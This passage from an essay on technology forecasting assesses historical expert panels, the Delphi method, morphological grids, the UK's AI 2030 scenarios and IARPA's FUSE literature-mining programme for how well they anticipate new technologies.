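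But the category was decades old. *The Pumpkin or the Tiger?* (Guston, 2012) traces the term "atomic energy" to the chemist Frederick Soddy in 1903. H. G. Wells, who had read Soddy, imagined a war with atomic weapons in a 1914 novel. The physicist Leo Szilard read the novel in 1932. The next year, after seeing a report of Rutherford's speech, he worked out how a chain reaction could release the energy. Szilard did not want the idea to become public because Wells had made the danger so vivid.

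A panel in 1937 could therefore have listed nuclear energy without predicting fission. Szilard's chain reaction needed an element that emits more than one neutron when a neutron hits it, so the panel could even have said what to look for. This is specific enough to count as a useful warning under the standard for grain. However, Szilard would have had to tell the panel about his idea, and the panel would have had to trust a novelist and a little-known refugee over Rutherford.

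Experts can also fail to mention an idea they have already met. In January 1945 a listener to a BBC radio programme asked what technical uses Einstein's theory of relativity might have. The panel, which included the chemist Michael Polanyi and the philosopher Bertrand Russell, could not think of one. The first atomic bomb exploded six months later. Polanyi took the episode as evidence that the practical results of science are unpredictable. Guston replies that two clever people failing to think of a use does not show that nobody could, and that Polanyi had discussed the chain reaction with Szilard years before.

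### Overlooked, hidden or not yet knowable

The panel missed antibiotics and the jet engine, although information about both was available in libraries. A broader panel, or one that read more widely, might have caught them.

The US Army demonstrated a radar set to the Secretary of War in May 1937, two months before the report came out, but military secrecy kept the work from a civilian planning committee. Rocket researchers kept quiet for fear of ridicule. Townes, then a student at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), knew about its rocket research only because two good friends were doing it. Their sponsor, the aeronautical engineer Theodore von Kármán, had them keep quiet because science fiction had made rockets disreputable. National Space Society's *Reaching for the High Frontier* recounts that the American Interplanetary Society renamed itself the American Rocket Society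 in 1934 to reduce public ridicule. Some rocket research was still public, since Robert Goddard had published an account of his liquid-fuelled rockets in 1936. Reading more papers does little about real secrecy, which also surrounds unreleased models inside AI companies. To learn about secret work, a panel needs a member with access to it, or the people doing the work need a reason to share it.

Fission, the transistor and the laser were not yet knowable to a panel, because no member could have reported a discovery or a design that did not exist. Townes described how one organisation nevertheless prepared for the transistor. In the 1930s Mervin Kelly, the research director at Bell Laboratories, saw that physicists were beginning to understand how electrons move through solids, and hired some of them. One recruit, William Shockley, tried to make a solid amplifier early in the Second World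 War and failed. A few years later Walter Brattain noticed something odd in his measurements, and John Bardeen, next door, realised that it was amplification. Townes did not believe that Kelly had foreseen the transistor, although some people credit him with it. Kelly had bet on a field without naming what would come out of it. This is an attractive way to prepare for the unknown, but its success rate is hard to judge because lectures seldom mention laboratories that bet on a field and got nothing.

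Four or five of the eight misses were known to somebody, which somewhat supports the Defense Science Board's view that surprises have usually been foreseen. The panel's recall can't be calculated from Townes's list, because he listed only what the panel had left out. He also chose famous successes, mostly from physics, and a historian of medicine or farming would have chosen differently. Townes thought few experts at the time could have written a better report.

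### The 1945 forecast for the Air Force

Von Kármán soon ran a panel of his own. In September 1944, General Henry Arnold, commander of the US Army Air Forces, asked him to forecast the science that would shape air power decades ahead. Arnold told the scientists to "forget the past". Von Kármán recruited about three dozen experts, who produced a set of volumes called *Toward New Horizons* in December 1945 (Gorn, *Prophecy Fulfilled*, 1994). *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) calls it arguably the beginning of modern technology forecasting.

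The AAF Scientific Advisory Group is the strongest candidate for a panel that foresaw future technologies. Its interim report of August 1945, *Where We Stand* (AAF Scientific Advisory Group, 1945), set out eight "fundamental realities" of future air war. It predicted, among other things, that aircraft would fly much faster than sound, unmanned weapons would hit targets thousands of miles away, and small amounts of explosive would destroy several square miles. Target-seeking missiles would defend against aircraft, and crews would navigate, land and find targets in any weather. Commanders would have perfect communication with every fighter, and fully equipped airborne forces would strike at distant points. Most of this came true. An American pilot broke the sound barrier in 1947, and the first intercontinental missiles entered service at the end of the 1950s.

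The remaining prediction was that only very fast aircraft or missiles would get through modern defences. That was wrong, because the American stealth aircraft of the 1980s flew slower than sound and relied on being hard for radar to detect.

Many of the successes were already flying in 1945. Germany had been firing the V-1, an unmanned jet-powered bomb, and the V-2, a rocket with a range of about 250 miles, since 1944. German engineers had finished drawings and calculations for a two-stage rocket designed to travel about 3,000 miles. A rocket-powered fighter had reached 623 miles an hour in October 1941. The swept-back wing, which made supersonic flight more practical, dated from a 1935 paper by Adolf Busemann. The US Navy had used a radar-guided homing bomb in the Pacific, and the atomic bomb had destroyed Hiroshima 16 days before von Kármán submitted the interim report. Arnold had already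 mentioned supersonic aircraft, crewless aeroplanes and atomic energy in his request.

So the forecast belongs mainly in the first grade, though some items that were news to American generals belong in the second. It still took judgement to see that a 250-mile rocket could lead to a transoceanic one, which many well-informed people doubted. The panel deserves credit for that and for giving more than ten years' notice of intercontinental missiles, but its members were extrapolating from machines they had inspected.

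Von Kármán's team had access that the 1937 panel lacked. It followed the Allied armies into Germany and examined a secret research institute disguised as farmhouses near Braunschweig. The team collected about 3 million documents, weighing 1,500 tons, and colleagues interviewed more than 400 engineers and technicians from the German rocket programme. In Moscow, where the hosts controlled the tour, von Kármán saw no military equipment, so having the right experts made little difference.

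The forecast also had misses and false alarms. Daso, in *New World Vistas*, writes that it "did not envision the impact of the computer on the Air Force". The summary volume briefly mentions automatic computers as part of the machinery for aiming weapons, but this still counts as a miss because their effect was so much larger. Von Kármán hoped that nuclear power would give aircraft almost unlimited range. The United States spent about $1 billion on nuclear aircraft before President Kennedy cancelled the programme in 1961.

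Some of the correct forecasts were plans that the Air Force carried out. Its leaders backed von Kármán's suggestions and in time built them into the institution, as Daso has described. They set up a permanent scientific advisory board, a research command and a large test centre, and funded an intercontinental missile programme. A forecast that an adviser writes for a customer with that much money is partly a recommendation about what to fund. The nuclear aircraft suggests that money alone could not make a forecast come true, so the panel's technical judgement still mattered. The report had less influence elsewhere because fewer than a hundred copies circulated and it stayed classified for nearly a decade.

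### The Air Force's later studies

The Air Force repeated the exercise about once a decade. Gorn (1988), in *Harnessing the Genie*, compares the first five studies, from *Toward New Horizons* to Project Forecast II in 1986. The second brought hundreds of academic scientists to Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in the summers of 1957 and 1958 to consider military uses of space. They focused on space most in the second summer, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. Later studies relied less and less on independent scientists and more on the Air Force's own staff, and they moved from basic science towards particular technologies. Insiders know more secret information, but they are probably less likely to bring in an idea from an unrelated field.

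*New World Vistas* deliberately returned to von Kármán's model and was completed exactly 50 years after his summary reached Arnold. Its organisers invited outside specialists and opened a web page to the public. They also briefed the panel chairmen on alternative futures and on a method of working backwards from an imagined future to the present. Daso, who attended as the board's historian, observed that most panels used only parts of these methods.

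Two of the panels' predictions did not require anyone to conceive a new category. The panels correctly predicted that uncrewed combat aircraft would fly alongside crewed ones. The Predator drone had first flown in 1994, a year before the study's report, and carried missiles into combat in 2001. The panels also expected large aircraft to carry directed-energy weapons such as lasers. The Air Force mounted a laser on a Boeing 747, and it destroyed a test missile in 2010, but the programme ended the following year.

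Who sits on a panel probably affects which categories it overlooks. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* examined the breakthrough technologies that the magazine *MIT Technology Review* picked, and found that many sounded like research disciplines. It argues that a science-based view of innovation steers forecasters away from products such as smartphones and apps. Ogburn's committee, led by a sociologist, had the opposite leaning. It noticed trailers and prefabricated houses but gave little weight to work in physics laboratories.

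### The Delphi method

Arnold also paid for the first studies by RAND, a research organisation that began by advising the Air Force. RAND's researchers developed the Delphi method to deal with the weaknesses of panels that meet and talk. According to the National Research Council, a dominant person can pressure others into changing their opinions, irrelevant discussion can affect the result, and members can fall into groupthink, where the wish to agree stops them from criticising an idea.

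A Delphi study replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires:

1. The organisers write a question and choose experts to answer it.
2. Each expert answers privately and gives reasons.
3. The organisers summarise the answers, usually with the median, and send the summary back without names.
4. The experts read it and decide whether to change their answers.
5. The organisers repeat the process until they reach a set number of rounds, the experts agree, or the answers stop moving.

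The best-known early example is the long-range forecast that Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer published at RAND in 1964. It covered six subjects, including automation, space and future weapons. For scientific breakthroughs, Gordon and Helmer first asked the experts to list those they thought were urgently needed and feasible within the next 50 years. In later rounds, the experts estimated when each breakthrough would happen, saw how the group had answered, and could revise their dates. Experts whose dates were far from the rest had to explain why.

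Panelists can easily add a new category only when they answer the opening question, but its wording excludes breakthroughs that nobody needs yet and those that an expert can imagine but considers infeasible. All the later rounds refine the group's view of items already on the list.

A Delphi study can lose a good answer if only one expert gives it. Suppose that in 1937 nine aeronautical engineers take part in a Delphi study of future aircraft. Eight list familiar prospects such as bigger airliners and better propellers. The ninth has watched a jet engine run on a test bench and lists jet aircraft. If the organisers keep only items that at least two people have named, they drop jet aircraft after the first round.

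Suppose instead that they keep every item and ask when each will first fly. For the jet, the nine answers are 1940, 1955, 1960, 1970 and five of "never". The median is the fifth answer, "never", and it would be the same if the ninth engineer had written 1938 or 1950 instead of 1940. The organisers send the median back to the panel. The engineers who said 1955 and 1960 are unsure, so they switch to "never", and seven of the nine now agree. The published summary leaves out the jet, or reports near-consensus that it will not happen. A German jet flew in August 1939, within a year of the ninth engineer's estimate.

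Anonymity makes the ninth engineer's position worse in one respect, because the others can't tell that the odd answer came from the only person who has seen the engine. The engineer could explain, but that might break a promise of secrecy.

### In defence of Delphi

The case for Delphi is that people in ordinary meetings tend to defer to eminent colleagues. A junior physicist would have needed unusual nerve to argue for atomic power in a meeting with Rutherford in 1933. When Townes was thinking of taking up radio astronomy after the war, he consulted Ira Bowen, the head of the Mount Wilson and Palomar observatories, who told him that radio waves would never reveal anything about astronomy. In an anonymous questionnaire, Rutherford and Bowen would each have had one vote, and nobody would have known which answer was theirs.

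Anonymity is an advantage, but it does not help when most of the experts share the mistake. Townes recalled that Bowen's attitude was common among American astronomers, so the median of their private answers would probably have been just as discouraging. Engineers and physicists built up radio astronomy, with Australia, Britain and the Netherlands ahead of the United States. A panel that included them might have got the answer right with or without anonymity.

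Delphi is also cheap and quick, and a median suits some questions. If nine experts all expect a technology and disagree only about the date, the middle date is a sensible estimate. But the method aims at the most probable future, and someone scanning for surprises wants the improbable answers too. The National Research Council notes a long-standing criticism that Delphi suppresses valuable information to produce a representative opinion.

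Later researchers changed the method to preserve disagreement. Around 1970 Murray Turoff proposed the policy Delphi, in which organisers look for the strongest opposing arguments rather than consensus. Petri Tapio's 2003 version sorts the experts' answers into clusters and describes a different future for each. In the invented example, clustering would probably separate the four engineers who gave a date from the five who said "never", and readers would learn that a large minority took jets seriously. Clustering is less certain to preserve an idea that only one expert supports.

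The simplest remedy is to publish every item that only one expert named, with that expert's reasons and without a group score. Most of these extra items would be false alarms that take up readers' time. The organisers could make the list more useful by asking each expert for an early sign that is easy to check. For Szilard's chain reaction, that sign was the release of extra neutrons, which physicists detected in uranium within a few months of learning about fission.

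## Constructing possibilities by combination and scenario

Scans and expert panels both depend on somebody having noticed something. A scanner with no signal can still construct possibilities, either by combining the parts of a problem in every possible way or by writing scenarios, which are stories about different ways the future could go. Because neither method needs anyone to have had the idea already, both have a better chance than a panel of reaching the third grade of novelty, a combination of known parts that nobody has conceived.

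### Zwicky's grid

The best-known method of combination is morphological analysis. Fritz Zwicky, a Swiss astrophysicist at Caltech, developed it in the 1940s and promoted it until his death in 1974. An analyst who uses it works through five steps:

1. State the problem precisely.
2. List its dimensions, which are the ways in which one solution can differ from another.
3. List the values that each dimension can take.
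4. Draw up the full grid, with a cell for every combination of one value from each dimension.
5. Remove the incoherent cells and examine the rest.

Ritchey (1998), in *Fritz Zwicky, Morphologie and Policy Analysis*, uses the example of a system that takes in energy in one form, converts it to a second and stores it in a third. Each form can be kinetic, electrical, chemical, thermal or nuclear, which gives a grid of 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 cells. The cell "chemical, thermal, kinetic" describes a combustion engine that spins a flywheel. Horizon scanners would be more interested in the cells that match no existing machine. The University of Udine's *Morphological Analysis*, a teaching guide, describes how Zwicky asked "Why not?" of each empty cell, and gives a nuclear-powered ceramic fan-jet as an example. The failure of the American nuclear aircraft program suggests that some cells are empty for a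 good reason.

Grids soon become too big to read. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) reproduces a 1962 grid of Zwicky's that has six dimensions of propulsion and 576 combinations. When Swedish defence researchers studied the future of the country's bomb shelters after the Cold War, even a simplified grid had 2,304 combinations, and the full version had more than 500,000.

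Ritchey (2002), in *General Morphological Analysis*, explains the shortcut, which is to check whether each pair of values can coexist. The smaller shelter grid has 22 values, which make only 201 pairs. Giving everyone the same quality of shelter contradicts giving some regions priority, so analysts strike out every combination that includes both. If the two dimensions have four values each, that decision removes 144 combinations. In a grid of 50,000 cells, about 500 such judgements usually remove 99% or more of them.

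This is efficient, but it's risky for anyone looking for surprises. Ritchey lets analysts strike out a pair if it is contradictory, implausible on the evidence or, at a later stage, ethically or politically unacceptable. Judgements of implausibility, unlike contradictions, depend on what people believe at the time, and one mistaken judgement could discard 144 possibilities that nobody has looked at individually.

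### Zwicky's own record

The Swedish Morphological Society notes that some people credit Zwicky as the father of the modern jet engine, but the dates make this unlikely. RIDER Institute's *Jet Engines and Jet Aircraft* (2024) places the first practical jet engines in the 1930s and early 1940s, and a German jet had flown by August 1939. Zwicky (1948), in *Halley lecture*, said that the Second World War was perhaps the first time anyone had consciously applied the full method. He became research director of Aerojet, an American rocket company, only in 1943. He also claimed that the method had led to "a whole series of remarkable jet engines". That may be true, but we would need to know which designs other engineers had overlooked to count these as catches.

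In *The Power of Morphological Thinking* (2020), the physicist Freeman Dyson counts Zwicky's 1933 discovery of dark matter as an outcome of morphological thinking. But Zwicky made that discovery by measuring how fast galaxies moved in a cluster, years before the date he gave for the method's first full use. The method seems to be a name he later gave to his own habits of mind.

Some forecasters also say that one of Zwicky's wartime grids contained the German V-1 and V-2 while the weapons were still secret, but the story is hard to trace to any wartime document.

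The best example of the method comes from Theodore Taylor, a student of Zwicky's who learned it at Caltech and took it to Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory. According to Dyson, Taylor imagined every possible arrangement of nuclear material and picked the ones that suited particular military missions. The results included small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Whether these were a new category or just smaller bombs depends on how finely we divide categories, but Taylor did find designs that his colleagues had not been pursuing.

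Zwicky's failures are easier to establish. In 1940 he urged the British to hang explosives on long wires in the sky for German aircraft to fly into. The physicist Patrick Blackett thought the idea impractical, but Churchill insisted on pursuing it, without success. According to Dyson, Zwicky never imagined the two inventions that did give the Allies an advantage, microwave radar and computer-aided code-breaking. A grid of ways to destroy aircraft would not have contained code-breaking, because the method's first step, stating the problem, had already excluded anything that doesn't destroy aircraft.

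### A grid that contains the laser

Nobody on record had conceived the laser in 1937, although physicists knew the parts. An analyst could have drawn up an eight-cell grid with three dimensions: the kind of wave (microwaves or light), how atoms emit it (spontaneously, or when other waves prompt them) and what happens next (it escapes, or it bounces back and forth in an enclosure). "Light, prompted, enclosed" is the laser, and "microwaves, prompted, enclosed" is the device that Charles Townes conceived in 1951. So a grid can reach the third grade mechanically, without anyone having the idea first.

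The example is unfair because its dimensions were chosen with hindsight. An analyst in 1937 might also have listed colour, temperature, polarisation and many other properties of light. Ten dimensions with four values each make just over a million cells, and nothing in the grid would have shown which one mattered. In the terms used for scoring scans, such a grid has excellent recall but almost no precision.

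Removing the implausible cells would probably have removed the laser too. When Townes was trying to build his microwave device in the 1950s, Isidor Rabi and Polykarp Kusch, two senior physicists in his department at Columbia, told him to stop because it would not work. If they had been checking the grid, they would have struck out the pair. A 2003 taxonomy of propulsion from the National Academies Press was pruned in a similar way. It excluded nuclear energy because of the weight of the shielding, which left 180 possible devices. It then set aside low-power processes, such as photoelectric ones, because they would probably find only niche uses, which left 72. That was a fair judgement, but one niche use was a solar-powered drone that stayed in the air for 64 days in 2022, far longer than any aircraft has managed on the fuel it took off with.

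The grid still has merits. It makes a group define its terms, and it records what the group rejected and why, which most scans don't. *Morphological prospection* (2009), by the futures researcher Joseph Voros, cites psychological research suggesting that people assess the future better if they have to examine the possibilities systematically before deciding. But these benefits apply only to dimensions that somebody has listed. Ritchey concedes that the output of an analysis is no better than its input, although he thinks that checking the pairs exposes careless definitions. It does, but it can't expose a missing dimension, because a dimension that nobody listed has no pairs to check.

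TRIZ, a Russian acronym for "theory of inventive problem solving," is a variant that tries to predict the direction of change. The Soviet engineer Genrich Altshuller began developing it in the 1940s by looking for patterns in patents. According to the National Research Council, its users assume that technologies follow certain laws of evolution. Under these laws, products give more benefit for their cost, rigid parts become flexible, microscopic components replace large ones, and single-purpose devices become part of larger systems. The user studies a technology's history, uses the laws to project it forward, and then states which engineering problems somebody would have to solve.

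Applying TRIZ to a 1970 desk telephone points to a smaller, more portable device that does several jobs. That description fits a smartphone well, but it also fits a cordless phone with an alarm clock. TRIZ's laws are so broad that few outcomes could contradict them, and the council illustrates them with past successes, such as the shrinking of computers. TRIZ is probably more useful for improving a product than for foreseeing a new category, because the user has to start from an existing technology.

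### The British government's AI scenarios

The Government Office for Science used a grid to write its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024). It consulted more than 70 experts and worked quickly, because the results had to feed into an international summit on AI safety in November 2023. The report lists five critical uncertainties, meaning factors that are both important and hard to predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can use it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate.

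The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an updated set, describes how the team turned five uncertainties into five scenarios. The team gave each uncertainty two plausible but extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. It then tested the outcomes against each other and eliminated 19 combinations as implausible or incoherent. Experts voted on the remaining 13 and kept the five they thought most diverse and informative. This selection rule is better for surprises than the median scores used in a conservation scan or a Delphi study, because an unlikely scenario can win votes by being different. But the experts voted only after the team had discarded the combinations it judged implausible.

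The office scored the finished scenarios from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| | Unpredictable Advanced AI | AI Disrupts the Workforce | AI "Wild West" | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | AI Disappoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Access | 5 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Safety | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

No scenario scores above 3 for cooperation, although half of the 32 combinations had the cooperative extreme. The gap was probably deliberate. The office wanted to give policymakers problems to solve, so it left out any largely benign future. But someone who read only the five scenarios would not know that half the combinations had gone unused.

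In the 2026 update, the office kept the same broad uncertainties but expanded them to six. Peer reviewers had pointed out that "use" mixed up how widely people adopt AI with what it does to their jobs, so the office made labour displacement a separate dimension. Six dimensions with two extremes each would make 64 combinations.

One of the new scenarios, Augmented Growth, shows why the extra dimension is useful. In it, people use AI widely, few lose their jobs, and countries agree on safety standards. The 2023 grid had no clear place for wide use without heavy job losses, because a single score had to cover both. Readers found this gap, which the grid had not revealed, and they didn't need a new concept to do so because job losses were already a sub-topic in 2023.

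A more serious limit for finding unforeseen capabilities is that the grid has only one dimension for capability, running from slow progress to fast. Any of the 32 combinations could have come true whether or not AI could find software flaws. The office listed specific capabilities separately, in a companion paper on the risks of frontier AI. To generate new categories from a grid, the office would have needed dimensions such as what an AI system acts on, what it does to it, and how much human help it needs.

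### Scenarios as tests of plans

Officials are supposed to test a policy by imagining it in each of the office's five scenarios and seeing where it fails. The office says in both reports that the scenarios are not predictions, and in 2026 it ruled estimates of their likelihood out of scope, so it would object to anyone grading them as forecasts.

Scenarios have been used this way since the method began. The National Research Council traces formal scenarios to RAND early in the Cold War, where Herman Kahn used them to think through nuclear deterrence. Kahn often began with a future with no surprises and then departed from it, because he thought such a future was unlikely. The council also argues that a forecast should be judged by whether it leads to better decisions than people would have made without it, rather than by its accuracy.

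That is a reasonable defence, since a fire drill is useful even if the building never burns down. But if scenarios are not predictions, one that partly comes true can't count as a successful prediction. The office also says that the real future will include elements of all five scenarios, so almost no outcome would count against them. Evidence that scenarios lead to better decisions is also hard to get. The office says departments across government have used the 2023 scenarios, but that does not show whether any policy improved.

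The defence also doesn't avoid the problem of the missing category, because a plan that passes all five tests can still fail in a sixth future that nobody wrote down. Officials who have tested a plan five times may even trust it too much. A set of scenarios used to test plans therefore needs good recall, whether or not anyone calls it a forecast.

Backcasting makes scenarios easier to check. The planner starts from an imagined future and works back to the present, noting the signposts that would appear along the way. The council adds that backcasting requires imaginative people to produce truly disruptive scenarios, so the method still depends on someone thinking of the possibility first.

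### Popper and Stanford on future knowledge

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that part of this difficulty was a matter of logic. He set out the argument in the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957):

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the course of history, to the extent that new knowledge shapes it.

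The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Popper argued that we cannot "anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would know it today. Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the invention of the wheel. When asked what a wheel is, the forecaster has to describe a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents it.

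Popper's argument is strong for the fourth grade of novelty, where a technology rests on a discovery not yet made. It does not apply to the second, where specialists already know about the technology and the scanner only has to ask them. In the third grade, an analyst who filled in the laser's cell in 1937 would have conceived the laser early rather than predicted somebody else's invention. Popper's argument allows this, so a grid is better understood as a way of inventing things on paper.

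Kyle Stanford, another philosopher, reached a related conclusion from history in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often support a theory by ruling out the alternatives, which works only if the right answer is among those they have thought of, and Stanford argues that it often was not. Darwin, for example, thought that each part of the body passed on its characteristics by shedding tiny particles that gathered in the reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might be alike because both had grown from the same inherited material. His evidence did not rule out that kind of explanation, which later scientists accepted. Because this has happened repeatedly, Stanford concludes that today's scientists are probably overlooking good alternatives too.

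Critics reply that there are far more scientists now, with better methods, so they miss fewer alternatives. Stanford has answered that modern funding and peer review make science more cautious. His argument concerns fundamental theories and has to be extended somewhat to cover inventions. It fits them best when experts rule something out. Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933 because bombarding atoms with protons used more energy than it released, which was true, but he had not conceived of a chain reaction.

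### Wells's atomic bombs

A good reply to both philosophers is that people can foresee what a technology will do without knowing how it will work. H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free* (1914) is the standard example. Wells had learned from Frederick Soddy's work that radioactive atoms hold enormous amounts of energy and release it slowly. He asked what would happen if somebody found a way to release it quickly, and imagined aircraft dropping atomic bombs that destroyed the world's great cities and left the ruins radioactive.

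Wells got the mechanism wrong. His bombs contain an invented element called Carolinum and keep exploding for weeks, and an airman drops them over the side by hand. Although nobody could have built a weapon from the novel, a government could have used it to start thinking, 31 years before Hiroshima, about who should control radioactive materials. That makes the novel's prediction specific enough to be useful by the standard for grain.

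Wells's novel did influence Leo Szilard, but more narrowly than people sometimes suggest. Szilard later recalled that it had impressed him, but that he had taken it as fiction and it had not set him wondering whether such things could happen. His idea of a chain reaction came from physics, and he took from Wells an understanding of the consequences. He applied for a patent in 1934 and assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936 to keep it secret. In December 1938, the same month Hahn discovered fission, even Szilard nearly gave up on the mechanism. He had failed to find an element that would sustain the reaction, and he told the Admiralty that there was no longer any point in keeping the patent.

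So Popper's second premise can be true and still leave room for useful warnings. Stanford's argument holds up better, because experts discard a function when they can't think of a mechanism for it. A scanner can guard against this by keeping a function on the list as long as no known law of nature forbids it, and recording the lack of a mechanism as a reason for doubt. The list will be longer and contain more false alarms.

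The reply is also limited, because some functions can't be described until something else exists. Wells could describe an atomic bomb in 1914 because atoms, bombs and aircraft were already familiar. But nobody in 1900 could have listed "finding flaws in software", because there was no software, and "breaking public-key encryption" meant nothing before mathematicians devised that kind of encryption in the 1970s. For functions like these, Popper's argument applies to the function as well as to the mechanism.

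### Why fiction looks prescient

People remember Wells's *The World Set Free* because atomic bombs were later built, so it is weak evidence that fiction is a good scanning method. Anyone who starts from the bomb and searches old novels for it will find Wells, much as the Defense Science Board started from surprises and found warnings, but will miss all the stories about inventions that never came. If writers publish 5,000 stories, each with one imaginary invention, and 1% of the inventions come true, an editor can fill an impressive anthology with the 50 hits even though the precision is only 1%.

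Some of the missing failures are in Wells's other books. He wrote about a time machine, an invisible man and a substance that blocks gravity. In *Anticipations* (1901), which he meant as a serious forecast, he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocate its crew and sink, but in September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in one morning.

Retelling also makes successful predictions look more accurate than they were. People repeat that Wells foresaw the atomic bomb but leave out that his bombs kept exploding for weeks. They also mention that he dated the crucial discovery to 1933, the year of Szilard's idea, which can only have been luck. Fiction can also help bring about what it describes. Robert Goddard, the American rocket pioneer, said that Wells's *The War of the Worlds* had inspired him as a boy, so some later machines resemble the stories because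 engineers had read them.

A fair test would choose the stories before looking at the outcomes. A researcher could take every story that one magazine printed in 1930, describe each imaginary invention at a fixed level of detail, and ask somebody who has not read the stories to judge which inventions came to exist. It would also help to separate the writers who worked as Wells did in 1913. He took an effect that physicists had measured but nobody could yet use, and asked what people would do with it. Horizon scanners could repeat that procedure without being novelists.

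## Searching publications and patents by computer

Software that searches publications and patents relies on signs that somebody is already building a technology. It sorts millions of documents into fields and picks out the fields that are growing unusually fast. No panel can read all the science published in a year, but a computer can count all the papers, so software might notice a field that no panellist has heard of.

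### How software finds a growing field

Analysts first need a definition of emergence with parts that a computer can measure. Rotolo, Hicks and Martin (2015), in *What Is an Emerging Technology?*, combined twelve earlier definitions into one with five parts. An emerging technology is radically new, grows fast compared with others in its domain, forms a coherent, recognisable field, could have a large impact, and has an uncertain future. Growth and coherence are the easiest to measure, by counting a field's papers or patents each year and checking whether they cite one another. The date when a term first appears gives a rough idea of novelty. Most of the impact is still to come, so counts of past documents cannot measure it.

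A typical search has four steps:

1. Collect papers or patents with their dates, authors and references.
2. Group documents that cite one another or use similar wording.
3. Count each group's output year by year.
4. Score the groups for signs of growth and flag the highest.

Klavans, Boyack and Murdick (2020), in *A Novel Approach to Predicting Exceptional Growth in Research*, used more than a billion citation links to sort 43 million documents into about 105,000 research communities, each working on a narrow problem. They measure growth by a community's share of all publications, because the database itself grows every year:

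annual growth = (share in target year ÷ share in peak year)^(1/n) − 1

The peak year is the year in which the community had its highest share of papers so far, and n is the number of years from then to the target year. Suppose a community produced 20 of every million papers in 2014, its peak year, and 30 of every million in 2017, the target year. Its share grew by a factor of 1.5 in three years, or about 14.5% a year, which is above the 8% threshold for exceptional growth. If the community had instead peaked at 25 per million in 2012 and fallen to 20 by 2014, its growth from the peak to 2017 would be only 3.7% a year. It would miss the threshold because much of the rise after 2014 only restored its earlier share.

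To predict growth, Klavans and colleagues combined four indicators: how recently a community had peaked, how new its papers were, whether it had started citing newer work, and how much it published in leading journals. Among communities with at least 20 papers in 2013, about 18% of those at their peak that year went on to exceptional growth, compared with under 1% of those that had peaked three years earlier.

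Rapid growth comes late in a technology's emergence. Rotolo and colleagues describe an early phase in which a technology is at its most novel, but its growth is slow or has not begun, and the field's boundaries are still unclear. By the time the papers multiply, the novelty is fading and specialists know the field well. A search for growth is therefore best suited to the second grade of novelty, where specialists know about something and the scanner does not.

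### The FUSE programme

In September 2011 IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced a programme to automate this kind of search (IARPA, 2011). The programme, Foresight and Understanding from Scientific Exposition (FUSE), ran until 2017. IARPA's summary, *FUSE*, sets out the hypothesis that technical emergence "leaves discernible traces in the public scientific and patent literature". The agency wanted software that could nominate both known and novel technical areas, in English and Chinese, and show analysts the evidence.

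Klavans and colleagues, who include the programme's first manager, write that the main difficulty was finding a defensible way to measure success. After consulting potential users, the programme settled on a minimum of 33% precision and 50% recall. This meant that if 100 terms were going to take off, a system had to catch 50 of them in a list of about 150.

A team at BAE Systems, a defence company, built one of the FUSE systems. *Forecasting Technology Emergence from Metadata and Language of Scientific Publications and Patents*, by Babko-Malaya, Seidel and colleagues, tested whether it could identify terms that would become much more common in patents three years later. For English patents, 52% of the terms it picked did so (precision), and it found 49% of all the terms that did (recall). For Chinese patents, the figures were 61% and 47%. The system beat the programme's minimum for precision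 but fell just short on recall. The best predictors were measures of how much inventors were already using a term.

The team also used data up to 2007 to forecast the use of ten computing terms in 2010. "Quantum computing" scored zero, the lowest of the ten, because it had rarely appeared in patents. That may have been a fair forecast for 2010, but anyone using the scores as a scan would have dropped the term. Yet quantum computing ranked first on one of the system's 200 or so indicators, which counted the inventors who used a term to describe their own invention. The combined score hid this, much as a median hides the estimate of the one expert who has seen a technology work.

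*Predicting the Impact of Scientific Concepts Using Full-Text Features* (McKeown, Daume and colleagues, 2016) tested another FUSE system on 5,923 terms. Using articles up to 2003, the system forecast how much more often each term would appear in three leading journals one to four years later. The forecasts for 2007 had a correlation of about 0.39 with the outcomes and accounted for roughly 15% of the variation. The system did pick out microRNA, a kind of small molecule that regulates genes.

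However, the programme's evaluators supplied these terms, not the software. They took them from papers published up to 2007, so the list drew on the period that the system was supposed to forecast. The list also left out rare terms because, McKeown and colleagues explain, a rare term might become common only years later, too late for their data to show it. That is reasonable for a test, but rare terms are the ones a horizon scanner most wants to find.

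Klavans and colleagues later applied the FUSE standard to their research communities. Their three-year forecasts from 2014 passed in six of nine fields, including computing, biochemistry and medicine, and failed in the social sciences and sustainability research. Across the nine fields in the older of their two maps of science, about 35% of the flagged communities grew exceptionally, compared with about 4% of all eligible communities, which is roughly nine times better than choosing at random.

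These forecasts covered only communities that already had at least 20 papers in the forecast year. When smaller communities were included, neither map passed in any year. The older map used documents up to 2012, and the software could assign later papers only to communities already on it, so a field that began in 2013 could not appear as a new community.

Eight of the top ten computing communities on the 2014 list grew exceptionally, including "software defined networks" and "internet of things". Both already had names and plenty of researchers by 2014. The 2018 list begins with generative adversarial networks, a method of producing artificial images that was introduced in 2014 and already had 964 papers. Klavans and colleagues acknowledge that their approach assumes research is predictable, and suggest using scenarios in fields where it performs poorly.

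### A system that would run continuously

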